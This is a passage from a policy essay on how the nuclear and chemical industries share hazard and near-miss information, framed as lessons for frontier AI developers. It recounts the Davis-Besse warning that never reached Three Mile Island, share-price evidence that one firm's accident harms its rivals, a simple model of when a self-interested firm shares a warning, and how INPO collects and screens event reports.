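# How the nuclear and chemical industries share hazard information, and what frontier AI developers lack

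## Three Mile Island and the warning that never reached its operators

The nuclear industry calls reports and analysis of events, faults and near misses at working plants "operating experience", and other plants use it to prevent repeats. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects this material and passes it on. The country's nuclear utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which reactor operators set up after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, does similar work across borders. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a code of conduct for safety, health and the environment, after the gas leak at Bhopal. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer to the problem, and several share safety and security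 information through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum.

INPO grew out of a failure to pass on a warning. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, another plant with the same make of reactor went through the opening minutes of the same accident but escaped serious harm. Engineers at the manufacturer worked out what had gone wrong and what could have followed, but their conclusions never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Much of what is known about this comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), better known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

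### How a stuck valve hides a loss of water

The unit that failed, TMI-2, was a pressurised-water reactor. Uranium fuel in the core heats water, which pumps circulate in a closed loop between the core and two steam generators. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate loop, where water boils and the steam drives a turbine. High pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch at TMI-2, keeps the water in the first loop from boiling. Cooling has to continue after the reactor shuts down. Control rods can stop fission in seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and at first gives off about 6 percent as much heat as fission did, which is enough to wreck the core if the water runs low.

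The pressure comes from the pressuriser, a large tank joined to the loop. At TMI-2 it usually held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above, and the steam acted as a cushion. If water fills the tank, the cushion disappears and the pressure becomes hard to control. Operators call this "going solid", and they were trained to avoid it. So they watched the water level in the pressuriser closely, and they also used it to judge how much water the whole system held.

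The pilot-operated relief valve sits on top of the pressuriser. It opens when the pressure climbs too high, releases steam and water into a drain tank, and should close when the pressure falls. If it sticks open, operators can close the block valve, a backup in the same line.

Suppose the valve sticks open and nobody notices. Steam escapes from the top of the tank, and the pressure falls throughout the loop. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so the water around the hot fuel soon begins turning to steam. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles push water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser. The level there rises while the system as a whole is losing water. An operator who trusts the level will think the system has too much water and will probably stop adding more, even though the reactor needs it.

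### Davis-Besse, September 1977

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that also supplied TMI-2. The company sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate, and he later described the event under oath in the President's Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979). A false signal shut a feedwater valve, a steam generator began to boil dry, and pressure in the reactor loop rose. The relief valve opened and did not close. Emergency pumps automatically began injecting water at high pressure. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and an operator, going by the level, throttled the pumps back. The crew took about twenty minutes to realise that the valve had stuck and to close the block valve. Perhaps half an hour later the level began to collapse, and they turned the injection up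 again.

The reactor was at only 9 percent power and the event did no serious harm. Safety engineers call this a precursor, a lesser event that shows how a serious accident could happen.

About thirty people at Babcock & Wilcox heard Kelly's briefing. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, told Kelly that under different circumstances the same operator action could have damaged a core. A second incident at Davis-Besse in October worried Kelly further. He went to the training instructors, who assured him that they taught operators to check pressure and temperature as well as level before cutting injection. On 1 November he wrote to seven colleagues, suggesting guidelines for customers and asking for their thoughts, but none of them offered any.

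One reply came from Frank Walters, in the department that dealt with customers. Walters thought the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given their training from the company, which assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction. That assumption was the problem, and it also contradicted what the instructors had said. Kelly decided that Walters had misread him and didn't go back to Walters or the instructors to settle the contradiction. He also didn't use the company's formal system for raising safety concerns with management because, he testified, he was not sure he had a safety concern. He took the matter to Dunn instead.

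Dunn was more certain. On 9 February 1978, thirteen months before the accident, he wrote to the company's licensing manager in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978) that it was fortunate Davis-Besse had been at very low power with nearly fresh fuel. At full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come uncovered. He proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection only when the plant's low-pressure pumps had started and had for about ten minutes delivered more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or when the pressure had recovered to its normal operating level and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual. An operator could follow this rule without knowing where the water was going, or even that there was a leak.

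In a second memo that month, Dunn reported agreement with the customer department on revised wording. Kelly read the memo and assumed that the instructions would go out, but they did not. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks".

Babcock & Wilcox had missed other chances to warn utilities. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, but the company did not tell its customers. Its training also did not stress that a stuck-open valve amounts to a leak in the reactor's cooling system. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had analysed the same combination of rising water level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to respond and never passed the concern on to the other utilities.

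The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also had the Tennessee Valley analysis, and one of its own officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC alerted no utilities on either occasion. An NRC inspector raised the operators' action at Davis-Besse, and after five months without results he bypassed his superiors and met with two of the agency's commissioners, one week before the accident. The NRC did publish a description of the Davis-Besse event, but it listed the event under valve malfunctions and left out that the operators had interrupted the injection.

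### The same fault at nearly full power

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, TMI-2 was running at 97 percent power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. Within seconds the turbine shut down, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the control rods dropped. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

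Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The pressuriser level kept rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him think too much water was being injected and the system was about to go solid. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor began to boil, which pushed more water into the pressuriser, and the crew responded by draining water out.

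Other signs pointed to a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but the crew had grown used to high readings because a valve there normally leaked a little. Water was collecting in the sump of the containment building. More than a hundred alarms had gone off, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were now pumping steam as well as water, and by 5:41 the operators had turned off all four, fearing damage to them.

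Operators shut the block valve at 6:22, two hours and twenty-two minutes after the relief valve opened, and the witnesses never agreed on whose idea it was. Almost another hour passed before anyone turned the injection back up. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been above the water.

The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods and put the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant. They never restarted it. Very little radioactive iodine escaped, and the commission expected any extra cancers to be too few to detect. The serious health effect was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, likewise describes a severe crisis that grew out of mistakes and misjudgments but did not become a catastrophe.

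The commission thought that Dunn's warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident, and the engineering supports that view. The core would have survived, even with the relief valve open, if the operators had left the injection alone. Pressure was falling when Frederick cut the flow, so Dunn's rule would have forbidden the cut. But the operators might not have followed the rule. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, already had a written procedure that required closing the block valve if the pipe below the relief valve passed 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, and the block valve was still open. Dunn's rule would also have had to overcome the operators' training. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the crew in an account titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Retraining the operators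 on a simulator might have made a good deal of difference, but another written rule probably would not have.

### Not sent, not read, not acted on

That doubt matters for anyone designing a system to share warnings, because the warnings before Three Mile Island failed at different points, and fixing one failure does not fix the others.

Most of the warnings were never sent. Babcock & Wilcox kept Dunn's analysis and the history of stuck valves to itself, and the NRC's description of Davis-Besse omitted the part that mattered to operators. Some of this was due to confusion, as with Kelly and Walters. But the Kemeny Commission also noted that utilities and suppliers often had a strong financial reason not to report problems that might bring stricter regulation, partly because nobody could be certain which of them would have to pay.

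Reports from other plants did reach Three Mile Island. Technical analysts with no nuclear background screened them without instructions and forwarded summaries that could take months to reach the right person. The man responsible in the training department often left them unread for several months more because he had other work. The process led to a single two-hour class a year on operating experience at other plants. If Babcock & Wilcox had mailed out Dunn's rule as a routine report in the spring of 1978, it could easily have still been unread the following March.

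Some warnings were read but not acted on, or acted on badly. TMI-2's relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident. In response, the utility installed the indicator light, which showed whether the valve had been sent a signal to close but not whether it had closed. The machines that purify the feedwater, which probably set off the events of 28 March, had given trouble for eighteen months without an effective repair. The Kemeny Commission described a lack of "closure" across the industry and the NRC, where people raised and even studied important safety issues but did not resolve them.

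These are failures of sharing between firms, which is meant to let plants fix problems that have already appeared at others. Reporting to a regulator lets an authority with legal powers judge whether a plant is safe and order changes. Disclosure to the public lets residents, journalists and voters judge both the firm and the regulator. One of these channels can work while another fails. The NRC investigated the Davis-Besse incident and published a description of it, but the operators of similar reactors still did not learn what to do. Metropolitan Edison mentioned difficulties at TMI-2 in weekly press releases, but the local news media did not follow up and often did not understand them.

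On the day of the accident, disclosure failed. Robert Reid, the mayor of nearby Middletown, telephoned the company's head office, which told him that no radioactive particles had escaped. Moments later, he heard on his car radio that particles had escaped.

Babcock & Wilcox had failed to warn its customers, and in October and November 1979 the NRC investigated whether the company had also broken the federal rule that requires suppliers to report safety defects to the government. The NRC's file is titled *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*. The Kemeny Commission wanted the regulator to impose substantial penalties on plant operators that failed to report new safety information. It also recommended routine notice to the public near a plant of any radiation reading appreciably above the normal background.

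### A call for the industry to police itself

The commission looked mainly to the industry to handle sharing between firms. It also wanted a stronger regulator, led by a single administrator instead of the NRC's five commissioners. But it had found utilities, suppliers and the NRC so preoccupied with voluminous regulations that they equated compliance with safety. It therefore concluded that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence" in addition to meeting government requirements.

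The commission's recommendations partly addressed each of the points at which warnings had failed. It recommended that the industry gather, review and analyse operating experience from all nuclear plants, and build an international network to get it quickly to those affected. Operators' training should draw on that experience continuously, which would make them less dependent on the diligence of one overworked reader. The commission also called for realistic deadlines for any changes to designs or practices that experience showed were necessary, and for a programme of independent evaluations to check plants' performance against the industry's standards.

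The utilities had created INPO by the time the commission reported on 30 October 1979, and the commission suggested that INPO might set the standards and conduct the evaluations. The industry had also set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center and a scheme to insure itself against the cost of buying replacement power after an accident. One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, thought these steps showed a genuine, if somewhat late, change of attitude, and that his colleagues' criticism of the industry's attitudes must apply mostly to the time before the accident.

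Bruce Babbitt, then governor of Arizona, was less satisfied. He wrote in a separate statement that some forty utilities were running reactors, and that the quality of their management varied far more than it did among large chemical companies or computer manufacturers. He questioned who should be allowed to run a nuclear plant at all, and was drawn to the idea of leaving the job to a few specialised operators. His objection matters for what INPO could achieve, because a report from another plant is of little use to a utility without the people to understand it. The commission found that Metropolitan Edison had lacked the knowledge, expertise and staff to operate TMI-2 or maintain it adequately.

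## The argument that competing operators are hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, many utility leaders were convinced that an event at any American plant would affect all the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman, who recalled the industry coming to this realisation and said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A licensee is a company with an NRC licence to run a reactor.

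Joseph Rees, a professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, took the title of his book from this remark. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the industry changed after the accident. INPO did not cooperate with the book, and Rees got INPO's documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which as a federal agency is subject to freedom-of-information law.

Rees argues that self-regulation transformed the safety of American reactors. He calls it "communitarian regulation", in which the firms in an industry form a community, develop standards of conduct that they come to treat as a shared morality, and put pressure on any member that falls short. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper written for a federal commission on nuclear policy, relies heavily on Rees's book. By its account, Rees found that a "fossil fuel mentality"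 had prevailed among utilities for two decades, with little appreciation of how much riskier a reactor was or how much oversight it needed. INPO set out to change that culture. Rees also found a more self-interested motive, which was to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

The community that Rees describes depends partly on conviction and partly on self-interest. The word "hostage" refers to the self-interest. A utility has little reason to accept other utilities' standards unless failures at those utilities can hurt it.

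The argument is that an accident at any plant harms every operator, because the public, investors and regulators do not distinguish careful operators from careless ones. If sharing lessons also makes accidents less likely, each operator gains by warning the others. Share prices provide fairly good evidence that accidents cost other operators money. Evidence that outsiders lump operators together is more mixed, and evidence that warnings prevent accidents is hard to find. Even if all of this is true, a firm gains from giving a warning only when the benefit to itself outweighs the disadvantages of giving it.

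### What one operator's accident costs the others

The nuclear industry did badly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told a presidential commission in 2010 that utilities had cancelled nearly 100 plants that were planned or under construction, and that the government had issued no new construction permits since the accident. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) also list tighter safety rules and delays in certifying finished plants in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*. But utilities had started cancelling reactors before the accident because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast, so the accident did not cause all of these losses.

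Share prices offer a cleaner test because they react within days. They reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so if an accident at one utility is bad news for the others, their shares should fall by more than movements in the whole market can explain. Economists call the unexplained part the abnormal return.

Bowen and colleagues applied this method to 83 utilities, and *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) summarises their results. Five weeks after the accident, the average utility had lost 4 percent relative to the market. The loss was 6.6 percent for utilities that got at least a fifth of their capacity from reactors, and 6.9 percent for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of TMI-2. Hill and Schneeweis compared 34 nuclear with 30 non-nuclear utilities and also found the largest losses among those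 most exposed to nuclear power. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found that investors demanded a higher risk premium on all utility bonds, and a much higher one if the utility had reactors.

Not everyone accepted these findings. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, studied the weekly returns of 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for sixty weeks on either side of the accident. They concluded that it had a negligible effect on every company except General Public Utilities, the parent of TMI-2's operator. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* objected that Bowen and colleagues' method can mislead because it assumes that a share's sensitivity to the wider market stays the same after the event. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found that this sensitivity had barely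 changed, and treated a nuclear accident as a problem for one firm.

The evidence for "no effect" is weak, although the objection to the method is fair. When Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in sensitivity to the market, they tested whether returns were abnormal on average over the sixty weeks after the accident. A fall of 6.6 percent averages only about 0.1 percent a week over that period. Weekly returns on the nuclear utilities typically varied by about 2 percent, which leaves an uncertainty of nearly 0.3 percent in the sixty-week average, so the test could easily have missed a loss of the size Bowen and colleagues reported. It found no significant abnormal loss even at General Public Utilities, which had cut its dividend and warned shareholders of bankruptcy.

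A stable sensitivity to the market does not settle the matter either. This sensitivity describes how a share will behave in a diversified portfolio, and a company can lose value while it stays the same. Chen and colleagues did find that the week-to-week variation in returns roughly doubled after the accident for both nuclear and non-nuclear utilities, but rose only slightly for the market as a whole. The turbulent interest rates of 1979 and 1980 may have caused some of the increase, since they strongly affect companies that borrow as heavily as utilities do.

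Chernobyl provides further and in some ways better evidence. The reactor was a Soviet design that had little in common with American plants, so the accident revealed little about the engineering of American reactors. Even so, Aktar found that 99 American utilities lost an average of 2.1 percent in three days, or more than $7 billion in total. Utilities with more than 40 percent nuclear capacity lost 2.6 percent, while those without reactors lost 0.2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study had found, oddly, that utilities with a modest nuclear share lost the most, but this pattern disappears under Aktar's more careful grouping.

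Barnett and King found a similar pattern in the chemical industry, where accidents are common enough to allow comparisons over time. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that injured or killed people. For each accident, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. Their sample covered 735 companies. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King excluded this disaster as too extreme but used its date to divide the study period in two.

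Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 percent, roughly what companies lost, on average over the whole period, from their own accidents. From 1990, after the industry had launched Responsible Care, the loss to other companies was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded and found no sign of it.

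These figures are less precise than they look. The study's 30,751 observations come from only 92 accidents, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together on any given day. Only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal. The general pattern is plausible and fits what chemical executives were saying at the time, but the difference between 0.3 and 1.1 percent is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of this size drove companies to organise. They think companies were worried about a much larger accident.

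### How well outsiders tell operators apart

To explain why investors mark down a company for another firm's accident, Barnett and King draw on the economist Jean Tirole, who argued that groups acquire a collective reputation when outsiders cannot observe individual members well. An accident at one firm is then evidence about all of them. Some investors and neighbours of a chemical plant may be able to judge its valves and training, but most have only the news to rely on.

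Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why a careful firm cannot easily separate its reputation from its competitors' by publishing its own record. If competitors publish nothing, outsiders have nothing to compare the record with, and activists may target the firm because it has given them something to scrutinise. Lenox calls this shared reputation a "reputation commons", a resource that any firm can damage at the expense of all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to cause the same problem.

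Some outsiders could tell firms apart but have reasons not to. A regulator often finds it easier to write one rule for an industry than a separate rule for each plant, and uniform rules leave less room for corruption. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. After Bhopal, according to one insurance broker, underwriters turned away even chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public.

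But the claim that outsiders cannot distinguish between operators is too strong. Aktar found that, among 88 utilities in the four days after Three Mile Island, the shares of those already in trouble with the NRC lost about 2.6 percentage points more than those of others with the same nuclear capacity. Utilities building reactors lost an extra 1.4 points. Investors were partly sorting companies by how much a tougher regulator could hurt them. They may also have been sorting by safety, but this is less clear because Aktar's "trouble" group also includes companies that were arguing with state regulators over who should pay for their plants.

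Aktar estimates that a utility with 40 percent nuclear capacity and no regulatory trouble still lost about 2 percentage points more than a utility with no reactors. Careful operators were therefore hostages too, though they lost somewhat less than careless ones. This difference probably helps, because an operator would have had less to gain from running its own plant well if investors had treated all operators alike.

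### Whether a warning prevents an accident

Shared lessons make accidents less likely only if the same fault could occur at another plant and someone there acts on the warning. The fault at Davis-Besse could have occurred elsewhere, but the reports at Three Mile Island went unread. How likely a shared lesson is to prevent an accident therefore depends on the people who receive it.

Companies that fear for a common reputation can protect it by having fewer accidents, or they can try to make outsiders react less to the accidents that happen. Barnett and King think that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked mainly in the second way, through plant tours, outreach to local officials and quick communication after an accident. They did not measure this communication directly, but they cite earlier studies in which members of the programme cut pollution no faster than other companies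 did. If they are right, a strong shared interest in avoiding blame can exist without much effect on safety, and firms that are hostages of each other will not necessarily exchange hazard information.

### When a self-interested firm shares

The conclusion of the argument, that each firm gains by warning the others, depends on quantities that can vary a great deal from one industry to another. A simple model makes them explicit. A firm that cares only about its own profits will share a warning if

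(n − 1) · Δp · (L − G) + q · S > c + k

Here n is the number of firms, so n − 1 of them receive the warning, and Δp is the amount by which it cuts each recipient's risk of an accident. The product (n − 1)Δp is the expected number of accidents the warning prevents, normally a small fraction of one. L is the shared loss, which is the loss that the firm deciding whether to share suffers from an accident at another firm. G is the business the deciding firm would gain from a rival's accident. The same side of the inequality includes the expected penalty for withholding, qS, where q is the chance that others find out and S is the penalty. The other side includes c, the cost of preparing and sending the warning, and k, the value of any competitive advantage the warning gives away.

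Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 22 firms, the warning cuts the accident risk at each of the other 21 by 0.0001, and the shared loss is $1 billion. The warning costs $2 million to prepare, and everything else is zero. It prevents 21 × 0.0001 = 0.0021 accidents on average, which is worth $2.1 million to the sender. That is slightly more than the $2 million cost, so the firm shares the warning.

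If each accident at a rival also brings the firm $0.3 billion of new business, an accident elsewhere costs it a net $0.7 billion, and its gain from sharing falls to $1.47 million. That is $0.53 million too little to make sharing worthwhile, so the firm keeps quiet unless it expects a penalty for silence to cover the difference. A one-in-ten chance of losing $6 million would be enough, since the expected loss is $0.6 million.

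Small changes to this example would remove the firm's incentive to share. It would stop sharing if it gained as little as $48 million from a rival's accident, less than 5 percent of the shared loss. It would also stop if sharing gave away an advantage worth more than $100,000. With 21 firms instead of 22, it would only break even by sharing.

The assumed cut in risk, 0.0001 per reactor per year, is also generous. According to Ellis, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. One serious accident in that time suggests a risk of very roughly 1 in 400 per reactor per year, so the assumed cut is 4 percent of the total. Bert Dunn's proposed rule for high-pressure injection might have been worth that much to the owners of similar reactors. A routine report about a worn pump would be worth far less, though it would also cost much less than $2 million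 to write.

When a company's shares fall after a rival's accident, the fall measures L minus G, because investors weigh the harm the company will suffer (L) against the customers it might win (G). Share prices alone therefore cannot separate the two. Even in fiercely competitive industries, the harm can exceed the gain. Barnett and King cite a study by Jarrell and Peltzman in which a recall by one drug company reduced its rivals' share prices by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

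### What the model leaves out

The model treats each warning as a separate decision, but operators deal with one another for decades. A firm that withholds a warning this year may receive fewer from others next year. Lenox points to work in game theory in which the threat of such retaliation keeps people cooperating. That threat makes sharing more attractive than the inequality implies, provided that other firms can tell when one has withheld a warning.

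The law can discourage sharing because a written warning may later serve as evidence, in court or before a regulator, that the firm knew about a fault. One could count this risk as part of c, but unlike the cost of an engineer's time, it may be very large and will be hard for the firm to estimate in advance.

Shared losses also differ between firms. Aktar's results suggest that a utility with half its capacity in reactors has several times as much at stake as one with a tenth, and a company close to bankruptcy may not care about losses beyond what it is worth. Managers may also see these losses differently from shareholders. A diversified investor loses little from an accident at one utility, but a plant manager whose career depends on nuclear power can't spread that risk.

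Firms must also recognise that they have a warning to give, and Joseph Kelly's doubts at Babcock & Wilcox show that they may not. In the model, someone in the firm has already worked out what happened, what it could lead to elsewhere and roughly how likely that is. This analysis is often the hardest part, and a firm that would happily share a finished one may never pay for it to be done.

Finally, the inequality includes only money that the firm gains or loses. Harm to people who live near a reactor enters it only through what their anger or lawsuits cost the industry. A firm that satisfies the condition may therefore share a good deal of hazard information, but still much less than its neighbours would want.

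### Were the utilities competitors at all?

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices. A household in Harrisburg that had lost faith in Metropolitan Edison could not switch to a utility in Ohio. Few industries had less to gain from a rival's accident, or less to lose by sharing operating know-how. In the model, G and k were both close to zero.

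A utility that loses a reactor has to buy replacement power, so a neighbour with spare capacity can gain by selling it. Aktar tested whether investors expected such gains by checking whether utilities with spare capacity did better after both accidents, and found no significant effect. Some utilities without reactors rose in value after Chernobyl, but as a group they hardly moved.

Price regulation also affected how much shareholders lost, which could weaken the hostage argument. Kaufman, Bodilly and Poling (1980) examined how regulators divide the costs of unplanned shutdowns, including the one at Three Mile Island. The regulators were mainly concerned with who should pay the utility's own costs, such as repairs and purchased power. A commission that lets a utility pass these costs on to its customers reduces shareholders' losses from an accident or a new safety rule. But the same commission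 may let the utility charge customers for the staff who write up its near misses, which makes sharing cheaper. It is not obvious which effect was larger.

The term "competing operators" only loosely fits the utilities that formed INPO in 1979. They competed for investors' money, and their managers no doubt compared themselves with one another, but they did not compete for most of their customers. INPO therefore doesn't prove by itself that commercial rivals will share hazard information.

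Later events offer a partial answer. From the 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, and some companies began selling the output of their reactors at market prices. INPO survived the change, and Ellis testified in 2010 that every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States had been a member continuously since the institute's founding. By then consolidation had left 26 members, running 104 reactors in 31 states. The chairman of INPO's board was also the chief executive of Constellation Energy, which sold much of its power in competitive markets.

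This suggests that INPO did not need protected monopolies to last, though it may have needed them to get started. By the time the markets opened, INPO had been inspecting plants for more than a decade, and the utilities' mutual insurer required its policyholders to belong to INPO, so a company that disliked sharing with competitors could not simply leave. Continuous membership also doesn't show how frank the members were, because a company can pay its dues and host inspectors while writing less detailed reports than it used to.

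Competition in electricity is also milder than in most industries. Power from a well-run reactor is the same product as power from a badly run one, so an operator does not win customers by having better safety procedures. Many plants also sell in different regional markets and do not compete with each other. Operating knowledge does have commercial value, because a plant that avoids shutdowns sells more electricity. In the early 1980s the typical American reactor produced 63 percent of what it could have produced running constantly at full power, and by 2010 it produced more than 91 percent. An operator that helped a nearby competitor improve that much would give up some commercial advantage, but a national order to shut reactors down, or public revulsion against nuclear power, would probably cost it far more. INPO's survival is therefore good evidence that sharing can withstand some competition,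 but little can be inferred from it about an industry in which the shared knowledge is itself the product.

### Why a common interest is not enough

The invented firm in the earlier example stood to gain $0.3 billion from a rival's accident, so it kept its warning to itself. An accident costs each of the 21 firms that did not have it $0.7 billion, after allowing for the business they gain. The warning would have prevented 0.0021 accidents on average, so it was worth about $31 million to the industry, not counting the cost to the firm that has the accident. The firm still withholds it because sending it would cost $2 million and the firm would receive only $1.47 million of the benefit.

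The other 21 firms would gain by paying the missing $0.53 million between them, but each would gain more if the rest paid. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this free-rider problem in 1965. When people cannot be shut out of a benefit, each has a reason to enjoy it without contributing, so the group may fail to obtain something that every member wants.

Barnett and King found that after 1990, accidents at companies that belonged to Responsible Care did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected from others' accidents than non-members were. Companies that paid to take part therefore benefited those that had stayed out. Barnett and King say they cannot explain why firms joined on these terms.

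Lenox suggests that a few companies may have so much to lose from the collapse of a joint effort that they will sustain it even if others benefit without contributing. Lenox also suggests that taking part may help a company in court by showing that it followed accepted practice. This legal benefit attracts poor performers as well as good ones. Lenox found that dirtier firms in the chemical industry tended to join, and they could do so without much fear of expulsion.

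The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups can sometimes overcome free riding without a government forcing them to. Fishing and farming communities have managed shared waters and land for generations where members could agree on rules, see who was breaking them and enforce them. Enforcement is harder for companies. Lobstermen in New England have cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, but American companies may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law restricts them from jointly boycotting a competitor. A firm facing punishment from a voluntary industry body can also resign.

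A body that circulates warnings has an advantage over one that only protects an industry's reputation, because it can withhold its reports from firms that do not contribute. But withholding them is dangerous for everyone, because a reactor operator cut off from other plants' experience becomes more likely to have an accident that harms all the other operators.

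## How INPO turns one plant's event into a lesson for all

INPO charges every member dues and analyses events centrally, so no utility has to pay for the work alone. Its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) describes the system. When INPO wrote the chapter in January 2025, it had a budget of about $110 million and 22 members, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that it has about 300 permanent staff and 60 people on loan from the industry.

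The loans usually last 18 to 24 months, and loaned employees make up about a third of INPO's technical staff. INPO also expected utilities to lend it about 650 people during 2025 for short assignments, such as inspecting one another's plants. These people bring INPO recent experience of running a reactor and return to their utilities knowing how other plants do the same job.

### Getting the event out of the plant

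Every American nuclear utility must run a corrective action programme, in which staff analyse anything that departs from normal operation. Events that could interest other plants then go into a database that INPO runs and all its members can search. The plant must enter a preliminary record of the most urgent events within six working days of discovering the problem. It has about a month for less urgent events and 90 days to file a complete record of routine ones. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) put the total at more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 from each station, and said that stations typically reported an event in less than 50 days.

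Soon after Three Mile Island, the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center began work on what became the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. INPO joined in 1980 and took over its management in 1981. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982) describes how it worked at first. The main input was the licensee event report, which federal rules already required utilities to send to the NRC. Utilities mailed a copy to INPO at the same time. They filed about 4,900 of these reports in 1981, up from 900 in 1973, because there were more reactors and the NRC had tightened its reporting rules.

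INPO also asked utilities to post important events promptly on a computer network called Nuclear Notepad. If INPO heard of an unposted event, its staff asked the utility to post it. If the utility did not intend to, the staff asked permission to post a notice themselves. Each utility named a person to answer INPO's questions.

This first step addresses the failure to send warnings before Three Mile Island. The questions matter as much as the reports, because a report can leave out the crucial part, as the NRC's description of Davis-Besse did. INPO told its reviewers that an event's significance "cannot always be inferred directly from the event report", and to call the plant or the reactor's manufacturer when something seemed missing.

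INPO's system still has a gap because its reporting duties fall on utilities, while suppliers take part voluntarily, as 18 did in 2007. Bert Dunn, who saw the significance of the event at Davis-Besse, worked for the manufacturer. Today Davis-Besse would have to report the event to INPO, whose analysts would have a chance to reach Dunn's conclusion without him. But if a supplier's engineer finds a flaw that has not yet caused an event, other plants will hear of it only if the supplier discloses it, which federal law requires for some defects.

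### Why most reports go no further

After the accident, the NRC required each utility to keep its operators supplied with lessons from other plants, without routinely sending staff so much unimportant material that it hid the urgent items. A utility working alone would have struggled to do both, because five thousand reports a year is about twenty every working day. If the forty or so utilities running reactors had each screened every report, they would have done about 200,000 readings a year, nearly all of them duplicates. The NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982), a letter to all reactor operators, endorsed INPO as the central screener. It added that the programme could reach its full potential only if all utilities both supplied reports and acted on what came back.

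Experienced engineers at INPO reviewed each report and sorted it using a one-page sheet. An event counted as significant if, for example, equipment and its backup failed together, a single cause produced several failures, or the plant behaved very differently than engineers expected. Leaking seals and slightly misadjusted instruments counted as not significant. The sheet also had a "maybe" category with follow-up questions. If a problem had damaged major equipment or caused a long outage, the reviewer asked whether the outage had lasted ten days or more. If a fault kept recurring, the reviewer asked whether it was becoming more frequent.

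Davis-Besse would have met at least two of the tests for significance. One covered events that could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions, which had worried Dunn. Another covered errors that came from a fundamental misunderstanding of how the plant behaves. INPO wrote the sheet after Three Mile Island, so it is not surprising that it fits the earlier event at Davis-Besse. The next precursor may look quite different, and INPO warned that the sheet could not replace an engineer's judgment.

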